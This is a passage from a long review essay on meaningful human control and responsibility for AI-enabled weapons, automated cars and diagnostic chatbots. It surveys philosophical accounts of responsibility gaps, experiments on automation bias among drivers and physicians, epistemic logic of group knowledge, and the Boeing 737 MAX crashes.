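Sceptics can use this idea against shared control, because an organisation may divide responsibility carefully on paper and still let one visible person take all the blame. But the idea counts at least as strongly against the view that the user should be in control. If an operator must approve every strike, there is always someone nearby to blame, even when the operator could not have known that the target was wrong. Asaro and others who favour user control would forbid systems that put people in this position. Someone has to enforce that ban, though, and manufacturers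 and commanders have less reason to support it if the operator takes the blame for their mistakes.

Sparrow expects armies to hold the commander responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does. This could turn the commander into a crumple zone too, depending on what the commander could have found out and changed beforehand.

### Whether people inside the system still make their own decisions

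The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better information would be enough to solve the problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she objects to treating an AI-enabled weapon as a tool that leaves its user in charge. Such a weapon is a network of sensors, data, software, screens and people. The technology influences what the people notice, how fast they have to act and which options they consider.

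Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Schwarz relies on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. An operator who picks from a list of targets selected by software, on a screen designed for speed, may not be acting through a mechanism of their own.

Schwarz compares such software with a human commander. An operator who receives an order that is unfair to people with darker skin may know the commander's background and prejudices, and therefore have grounds to challenge the order. If the software has a similar bias, a biased recommendation may look like any other. Operators could learn how a system behaves through long experience, but frequent updates change its behavior.

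Engineers usually respond to such problems with better displays. Schwarz thinks this cannot fully solve them, because a display also directs the user's attention and so further influences the judgement it is supposed to support. Some of the mismatch between human and machine reasoning also results from how machine learning works, so engineers cannot remove it. Schwarz also fears that soldiers who rely on such systems will lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing. Schwarz still values meaningful human control as a legal concept, since it can preserve a minimum of human involvement.

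The argument is strongest for operators who have seconds to decide, and weaker for designers and planners, who may have months and can ask for more tests. Influence alone does not remove agency. Maps, advisers and superior officers have always affected what a commander sees and considers, so Schwarz needs to show that software does something worse. The best evidence is that people can question an adviser more easily than a neural network, but this is a difference of degree, and better methods of explaining a system's decisions could reduce it.

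The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) rejects the related idea that some moral agency passes to the machine. He argues that a machine can control a weapon in the limited sense that it chooses among options and corrects itself using feedback. But it does not understand the moral significance of what it does or act for moral reasons, so only people can be responsible. This doesn't answer Schwarz's main worry that people could keep the responsibility while losing the abilities they need to exercise it.

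### Joint responsibility

Miller also addresses the problem of many hands through the idea of joint action, in which each person intentionally does their own part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a shared aim. Each is then responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts confirm what he is doing, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. None of them could have done this alone, but they all want to kill the man if, and only if, he is laying a bomb. On Miller's account, each person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it, so the analysts cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that someone else fired.

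Miller extends responsibility to politicians and commanders who use a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This is a direct reply to Sparrow, because these people chose to take the risk even though they did not choose the target. Miller nevertheless wants to ban weapons that no human can override after launch.

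The account works best for a group like the drone crew. A designer who wrote the drone's software years earlier had no aim concerning this man, so their share of responsibility has to come mainly from what they knew about the software. The three car suppliers are a harder case because none of them knew the combined risk.

For such cases, Miller proposes redesigning people's roles so that someone has a new duty. Miller also suggests that courts could hold a whole institution criminally liable when many small contributions add up to a very bad outcome. Punishments could vary with each member's contribution and extend to those who only failed to stop or report the others. The new duty could prevent faulty cars from reaching the road, while punishment comes afterwards and helps to prevent harm only if fear of it makes people look for risks outside their own department.

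### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate has focused on the wrong gap. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that this idea is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

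This argument works against their definition but not against Sparrow, who claims only that a just war requires someone who can answer for the killing, and that an autonomous weapon may leave no such person. He doesn't need to claim that blame is fitting.

Their other arguments are more useful. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, while others result from someone else's earlier failure. If the safety officers at a factory forget to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, they are to blame even though other people were running the machine. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly to blame for harms caused by machines.

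Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about *control gaps*, where an agent has less control than it morally should or, if it is a machine, imitates less control than it should. They identify these gaps by asking whether the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap even if nothing happens, while a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in their eyes may have none.

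The people who design, build and regulate artificial agents have a duty to close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do so:

- **Moral agency:** make the agent itself capable of responding to moral reasons, which they consider more realistic for organisations than for machines.
- **Meaningful human control:** enable people to understand the machine and correct its decisions.
- **Safety engineering:** add barriers that prevent failures or limit the damage.
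- **Social control:** restrict where and how people may use it, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The fleet of cars has a control gap as soon as its combined fault rate exceeds 2 percent, so people can discover the problem before anyone gets hurt. Under a theory that only identifies culprits, they would have to wait for a crash. But a duty that falls on designers, manufacturers and regulators in general can recreate the problem of many hands, because each may expect another to check the combined rate.

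### Giving each role its own duty

Simpson and Müller divide the duties more precisely, using a bridge as their model. A public authority makes sure the bridge meets a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it must have. Engineers build to that level, and drivers obey the posted limits. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the blame falls on the engineer and probably the inspector too.

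For autonomous weapons, public authorities would have to regulate design and manufacture, engineers would have to build to the required standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed in their duty would be blameworthy for the resulting deaths.

Even if everyone did their duty, some deaths could be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller imagine a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They would allow it only if it put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would and kept that risk as low as the technology allowed. They accept the resulting gap in blame, as people do when an exceptional flood destroys a properly built bridge. Statistics help here to decide whether anyone failed in their duty, although Matthias thought they could not settle responsibility for a single error.

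Sparrow could object that the victims' relatives are still owed an answer. They could at least get an explanation from the officials who approved the weapon, even if those officials were not at fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* separates a gap in culpability, where nobody is fairly to blame, from two gaps in accountability, where people cannot explain or justify what happened, and a gap in active responsibility, where people do not do what they should to prevent harm. Simpson and Müller leave some of the culpability gap open but could close much of the other three.

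In the example of the three car suppliers, a rule that the car maker must pay for every crash would give victims someone to claim from, but 297 cars would still develop faults unless the cost led the maker to investigate. Blaming the last driver would change even less. If the regulator instead made the car maker responsible for the combined risk, the maker would have to calculate it and could require each supplier to reduce its fault rate to 0.67 percent. The maker would first need to know each supplier's rate and whether the faults were independent. If hot weather caused all three faults in the same cars, the combined rate could be as low as 1 percent, and the fleet would already be within the limit.

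## Whether end users can do the controlling asked of them

Most partly automated cars still depend on a driver to catch whatever goes wrong on the road, even when the manufacturer has to check the combined risk of the car's parts. Diagnostic software likewise depends on doctors to catch its errors. The views described so far differ partly on whether users can do this job, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it.

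Users can fail to control a system because they lack knowledge, time or attention, or authority. The driver of the low-sun car may not know about the camera's weakness, may be looking elsewhere, or may brake and find that the car overrides the pedal. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also distinguish knowing how a system works from having the practical skill to handle it, which a driver who has memorised the manual may still lack.

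Many of the experiments measure *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Ignorance and inattention can both cause it, so a high rate alone doesn't show which remedy would work.

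### Drivers who feel in control

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for passages where a driver mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to a word about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Added up over the four tasks, the results were:

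| What the driver reported | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers' feelings of safety mostly matched the car's behaviour, but in 13 of the 50 safety remarks about unwanted behaviour, the driver felt safe anyway. One driver didn't mind sudden braking because they were supervising the car closely, with a foot on the accelerator ready to override it. Another felt safe when the car signalled differently from human drivers because they considered it the better driver, which gave them some reason to stop supervising it.

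These drivers were volunteers recruited through social media, and the interviews recorded what they said but not what they did. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) have since measured both in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came the other way. On every automated drive, it failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards them without any warning, so only the driver could prevent a crash.

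Each driver did four drives in each of two modes:

- **Shared steering:** the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, so the driver continually feels and corrects what the car is doing.
- **Traded steering:** the automation steers until the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, and then gives way completely. It takes over again once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

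With shared steering, drivers reacted to the failure much sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, used less force and kept a larger margin before a possible collision. In line with these measurements, they tended to give shared steering higher scores for control, safety and trust when they rated statements from 1 to 10 after each drive.

Shared steering produced both quicker reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But when George and colleagues compared individual drives, after allowing for the steering mode, they found that drivers felt more in control on the drives where they reacted more slowly. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Complacency could explain the result, but they doubt this because shared steering improved both reactions and the feeling of control. That doesn't rule out complacency, since a driver could still be more complacent on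 some drives than on others in the same mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between drivers' feelings and behaviour, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when its steering forces opposed theirs less, although it followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone. Drivers also felt about equally responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they would need to intervene, and this seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even in the mode that made intervening harder. Feeling responsible is therefore weak evidence that a driver can carry out that responsibility.

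The sample was small, and all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from a university community. They could steer but not brake, and neither mode gave the audible warning that a commercial system might. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of testing. The difference in reaction times is large enough to take seriously, but the link between slow reactions and feeling in control needs to be tested in a larger study.

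### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can plant errors in a program's advice and count how many its users miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in it had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

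Physicians offered sound chatbot advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of each group used it.

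An earlier experiment with mammograms found even larger effects. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, very experienced radiologists got 45.5 percent right, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and inexperienced ones 19.8 percent.

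Other studies found much smaller losses. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to mislead. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this was why, but having users answer first would be an easy safeguard to test.

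Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, so doctors will get wrong advice less often. We can't infer from this whether they will recognise wrong advice when they get it.

### Explanations, warnings and training

Designers often try to make up for users' lack of knowledge by having the system explain itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats, with any errors left in.

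| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
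| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning clearly gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that explanation, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

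In this experiment, the ranked list was associated with the most uncritical acceptance of the model's first choice. This is the more worrying result because a list looks like a safe design, given that doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model's answer was biased, physicians often failed to improve on their first diagnosis or did worse, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but together with the radiology results they suggest that an explanation can help people use good advice without helping them much to reject bad advice.

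A general warning may not help much either while people are using the system. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether patterns contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People without AI help misjudged 4 percent of those patterns. With the AI, unwarned people misjudged 35 percent and warned people 32 percent. The warning made more difference in the next phase, when everyone worked alone. The unwarned group still misjudged 24 percent of these patterns, compared with 15 percent for the warned group.

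A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and a rating supplied by three language models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

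The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. It is still the clearest evidence here that design can reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Someone else gave the physicians a reason to doubt a particular answer when they needed it, as a warning about low sun would do for the driver. The physicians did not become better judges of chatbots in general, and the lights could mislead them if all three rating models made the same mistake.

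The evidence on training is harder to interpret. The 44 physicians in Pakistan made many errors despite 20 hours of training, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent.

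Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at the task, since people who are guessing have little reason to reject a confident adviser. In practice rounds without advice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance.

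The most experienced radiologists were also the least swayed by wrong advice. Skill at the job may therefore protect people more than a short course about AI, though neither study assigned people to different levels of skill.

### Time and attention

The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time cannot fully explain their mistakes. Checking takes effort even when people have time, and the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. People may also focus on the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

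Adding alerts can make matters worse. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that clinicians ignore between 49 and 96 percent of the medication alerts that interrupt their work. The researchers interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision-support programs. One did not want "199 notifications", and others feared that a convenient program would make them lazy. But a few welcomed messages they couldn't click away, at least for dangerous prescriptions.

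Shared steering is the best evidence in these studies that design can reduce this kind of failure. It kept drivers physically involved, so they weren't idle when they had to notice a problem. The same solution is hard to apply to a weapon that acts faster than its operator, or to a doctor reading text. Kahn and colleagues changed the time limit and the difficulty of the images together, so their experiment doesn't show how much a few extra seconds would help.

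### Permission to disagree

People may see that a system is wrong and still follow it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" program that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

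The professionals followed the two programs equally often and neither very closely, but even this weak influence changed their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. Having the relevant knowledge and complete freedom to choose was not enough for them to protect applicants.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own idea of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a program, and feedback on whether their past decisions had been right, which supervisors need in order to improve.

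The physicians in Ghent wanted decision-support software to let them feel in charge, give them some idea of why it recommended a treatment, and allow them to overrule it. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues found that the feeling of control mattered more to the physicians than actual control, which is troubling given the steering experiment. Several preferred a program that made them give a reason before overruling it. Having to give a reason could stop careless decisions, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes this risk for Avola, a program that advises caseworkers on public benefits. The caseworkers formally have the final say, but they may be short of time, must justify departing from the advice, and may assume that the program merely applies the law.

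None of these studies tested whether professionals catch more errors when they have more authority. The steering experiment comes closest. Its drivers reacted more slowly in the mode that handed them full control of the wheel, which suggests that more authority helps little when people aren't ready to use it.

### Rare failures and long habits

The systems in the experiments made errors far more often than such systems usually do in practice. Advice was wrong in half of the cases in both physician trials and in 30 percent of the later mammograms, while the simulated car failed on every automated drive. A real driver may go months without seeing a dangerous failure. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, the experiments may underestimate how often people miss a rare error,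 even though rare errors do less harm in total.

The experiments were also short. Drivers in the simulator spent about 14 minutes on the test drives, too little time to grow bored or to learn how the car behaved. Over years, experience could teach users where a system fails, or make them forget how to do the job without it. The carry-over of errors in the dark-and-light-cell experiment shows that such a loss of skill is possible, but not how serious it would be for a surgeon or a pilot. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable and called for a long-term study of whether showing the AI's confidence would affect their training.

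Written cases and simulators also lack real consequences. Fear of harming a patient might make doctors more careful, while fatigue and interruptions might make them less careful. None of these experiments tested people who operate weapons in combat.

### When a poor supervisor is better than none

A supervisor who misses most errors may still be useful. Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong outputs but spoils a fraction *s* of its right ones. If all mistakes are equally serious, the supervisor reduces the total number of errors when:

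e × c > (1 − e) × s

As systems improve, supervisors have to become more selective about which results they change. For example, if a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the supervisor corrects 30 of them, supervision is worthwhile as long as the supervisor spoils fewer than 30 of the 900 good results. If a better system makes only 10 errors and the same supervisor corrects 3, spoiling 4 of the 990 good results would make supervision harmful.

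Some doctors may already be unable to improve on an AI system's accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76 percent on written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The physicians used the model as a reference and weren't told to supervise it, but the result shows that adding a human to a good system can lower its accuracy.

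Mistakes are rarely equally serious, however, and the supervisor's powers can reflect this. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. People who could only cancel an attack could not have made that mistake. Where stopping is safe, even an inattentive person with a veto can prevent some wrongful attacks and cannot start any, though they will also cancel some lawful ones. This argument doesn't apply to a system that shoots down incoming rockets, because stopping it at the wrong moment can be fatal.

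This supports part of the user-centred view. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to act as a fail-safe, and even an imperfect one may be well worth having. But the failures in these experiments are a reason not to give users the main responsibility unless tests show that they can exercise the control asked of them. Asaro and the ICRC could accept this and restrict any system that fails such tests.

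The most successful remedies, shared steering and the warning lights, came from people who designed the user's situation, which supports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view. Their view also gives those designers more to do. If a car's safety case depends on an alert driver, an engineer who understands the car but has never measured how quickly drivers react does not know what the whole system can do.

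The results also partly support Schwarz, since the ranked list shows how strongly a display can steer professional judgement. But the effects varied widely between displays, so designers can reduce the problem even if they can't remove it.

Those who locate control in organisations face the same difficulty, because planners and legal advisers who work with targeting software are also end users. They may have hours to decide when an operator has only seconds, but having 12 minutes per case did not keep the physicians from making errors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws on the study by Gaudeul and colleagues to recommend replacing reliance on individual overseers with a system of technical checks, training, clear rules and continuous monitoring. The study shows that individual overseers often fail, but it did not test whether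 such a system would catch more of the errors.

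## Whether knowledge held by different people can be combined

In the trial with warning lights, physicians scored higher when someone else gave them a reason to doubt particular answers. Control requires knowledge, and each person involved with an AI-enabled system usually has only some of it. Much of the dispute over human control therefore depends on how far people can combine what they know.

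### Knowing how and knowing when

Deane Baker argues that people cannot control a thing unless they know how to. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* summarises this argument using the example of an unlabelled switch, and adds an unmarked dial that lets a user turn a machine left or right but not choose how far. This user has "bare control", which would probably not count as meaningful. Users also need to foresee roughly what will happen. The handler of a well-trained police dog has done nothing wrong if the dog reacts badly to a change nobody could have expected, but may be fully accountable if the change was predictable.

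The person who knows most is not necessarily in control. When a trailer crosses in front of a car that is driving itself in low sun, the driver has the means to stop the car but the designer has the relevant knowledge, so neither really controls whether it stops. Months earlier, however, the designer did control whether cars of this model would drive themselves in low sun at all.

Unlike the person with the unlabelled switch, the driver knows what the brake does, but not that this is the moment to use it. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017), a paper in epistemic logic (the mathematical study of knowledge), describes a similar case. Three people vote, and any two of them can determine the result. In one situation, two of them get what they want by both voting left, and in another by both voting right, but they cannot tell which situation they are in. They therefore know that they have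 a winning strategy, but not which one it is.

### What a group knows before anyone talks

Epistemic logic also has exact terms for what groups know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines four main levels. The paper is about networks of computers, so applying it to the low-sun car is only an illustration.

| Level | Definition | When the designer and driver would have it |
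|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge (D) | Anyone who knew everything the members know would know the fact | From the start |
| Someone knows (S) | At least one member knows it | When the driver gets a warning |
| Everyone knows (E) | All members know it | When the car also alerts the designer |
| Common knowledge (C) | Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end | When both are in the car and hear the alarm together |

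Each level implies the ones above it in the table:

C ⇒ E ⇒ S ⇒ D

The driver knows that the car is driving itself towards a low sun (*A*). The designer knows that a car driving itself towards a low sun may not brake for a trailer (*if A, then B*). Together these facts imply that this car may not brake for a trailer (*B*). The driver and designer therefore have distributed knowledge of the danger, although neither knows about it.

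A group cannot necessarily act on its distributed knowledge. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that this knowledge can differ from what the members would know after talking. For example, before a designer and a driver talk, their combined knowledge may imply that "the car is in danger and the driver doesn't know it". Once they have shared everything, that statement is false because the driver knows about the danger. The paper therefore uses a separate symbol for what is true after a group has shared its information.

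A driver who knows about the danger can stop the car even if nobody else knows. The higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing what others know, matter when people rely on one another. Suppose the designer decides that the car needn't hand back control in low sun because the manual now explains the problem. This is safe only if drivers know about the problem, so the designer needs good evidence that they do.

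Public announcements can help people combine what they know, even when the announcements contain nothing new. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's mud but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father says this aloud and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then realises that the other must have seen mud, and when he asks again, both say yes. Telling each child privately would not have helped. A public recall notice similarly lets a driver, a garage and a hire company each expect the others to know about a fault. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) shows that sharing information within separate groups may not create this expectation. Engineers and regulators could conclude at separate meetings that a part is unsafe, and each group could still wait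 for the other to act.

Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot reach common knowledge if its messages might get lost, because every confirmation would itself need confirming. Safety rarely depends on common knowledge, however. For example, a car can keep steering until it detects the driver's hands on the wheel.

Knowing how someone else could prevent a harm may create a duty to warn them. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, start from the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. Her killer had told his psychiatrist at the university clinic that he planned to kill her, and the psychiatrist told the campus police. Her parents could have taken her away for a while but didn't know when she would be in danger, which the university could estimate. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a group C is to blame for not warning a group D if the harm happened and C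 knew how D could have prevented it. The designer of the low-sun car is to blame under this definition, since drivers could have prevented the crash by taking over whenever the sun was low.

The definition has two problems when applied to a design-use network. It equates what a group C knows with the group's distributed knowledge, so a group can be blameworthy for not giving a warning that no member knew enough to give. It also does not account for how burdensome a precaution is. The driver could have avoided the crash by never using the automatic mode, so the driver is also blameworthy under the definition, unless one excludes that option as unreasonable.

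### Getting the knowledge to someone who can act

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Michael Boardman and David McNeish, researchers at the British defence laboratory Dstl, separate the knowledge needed for control into several kinds. They list six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO research: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Predicting the low-sun car's failure requires both the driver's understanding of the situation and the designer's understanding of the system.

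There are several ways to bring the two together, and each can fail.

| Channel | What it could do for the low-sun car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in operating limit | Stop the automatic mode when the sun is low | The limit relies on the wrong sign, or designers did not foresee the condition |
| Warning | Tell the driver to take over | It comes too late, gets lost among other alarms or depends on the faulty part |
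| Manual | Explain the camera's weakness | The maker leaves it out, or the driver never reads it or forgets it |
| Training | Let drivers practise taking over in low sun | Skills fade, or an update changes how the car behaves |
| Test report | Show a regulator or fleet owner where the camera fails | The tests missed the condition, or a summary leaves out the detail that matters |
| Incident report | Tell the designer what happened on the road | Nobody reports near misses, or the reports omit the position of the sun |

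These channels differ greatly in what the driver must know and do. An operating limit requires no knowledge from the driver, because the designer has already built that knowledge into the software. With a manual, the driver must remember a general fact, perhaps for years, and recognise when it applies. With a warning, the driver doesn't have to recognise the situation unaided but has only seconds to respond.

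A warning also needs a source that still works when the system fails. Software that relies on the camera cannot warn about a trailer the camera cannot see. It could still warn about the low sun, whose position the car can calculate from the date, the time and its direction of travel. But most evening drives involve no crossing trailers, so this warning would often be unnecessary, and drivers might start to ignore it.

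The designer in this example already knows about the weakness. When nobody has found a weakness yet, incident reports from users may be the only useful way for makers to learn about it. Boardman and McNeish consider this feedback particularly important just after a system enters service, and essential again after its makers retrain it or its users take it somewhere new. They also want ways for people to report a loss of human control, and an organisational culture that supports such reporting. Some incidents may still go unreported, because a driver who brakes in time may not realise that the car would have failed to brake, and an operator who expects to be blamed has a reason to keep quiet.

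Even good information can go out of date. Boardman and McNeish warn that several AI-enabled systems working together may behave in ways that tests of each system didn't reveal, so people could control every system separately and still lose control of the combination. Their draft requirements for designers include giving a trained person enough time to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and intervene. But they leave each project to decide how much time is enough, and people often disagree about that.

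### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Most of these channels failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS because the aircraft's heavier, repositioned engines could push the nose too far up. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false data from a single sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to climb. The two crashes killed 346 people.

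Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. According to Fortune (2020), a congressional report described a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that this could be "catastrophic". Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft later told the investigators that he had approved a critical change to the software without knowing about this warning or some key details of how MCAS worked.

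Airline pilots knew even less. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. An alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's angle sensors disagreed did not work on 80 percent of the fleet, because Boeing had tied it to an optional display. Boeing planned to fix this in a 2020 software update and did not acknowledge the problem until after the first crash. It also tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

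The FAA could not make up for what the pilots didn't know because it didn't understand MCAS well enough either. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that an international panel of aviation authorities found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA had only "limited involvement", and that Boeing staff who did certification work on its behalf faced undue pressure. The documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, so a regulator who read all of them could still have missed how its parts worked together.

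People shared information faster after the first crash. According to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the agency ordered changes to the flight manual nine days after the accident, giving crews a procedure to follow if the horizontal stabiliser, which helps set the angle of the nose, moved by itself. The second aircraft crashed four months later.

It is therefore unclear whether better manuals alone would have saved the two flights. Good Morning America reported that US accident investigators found both crews faced many alarms at once, which probably added to their confusion. The pilot in the 2012 test presumably knew the aircraft better than most airline crews would, and still needed more than ten seconds. Pilots should have been able to learn about MCAS, but preventing one bad sensor from setting it off would have been safer. Only Boeing could make that change, which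 did not depend on how quickly a pilot could remember a procedure.

### What a general would have to know

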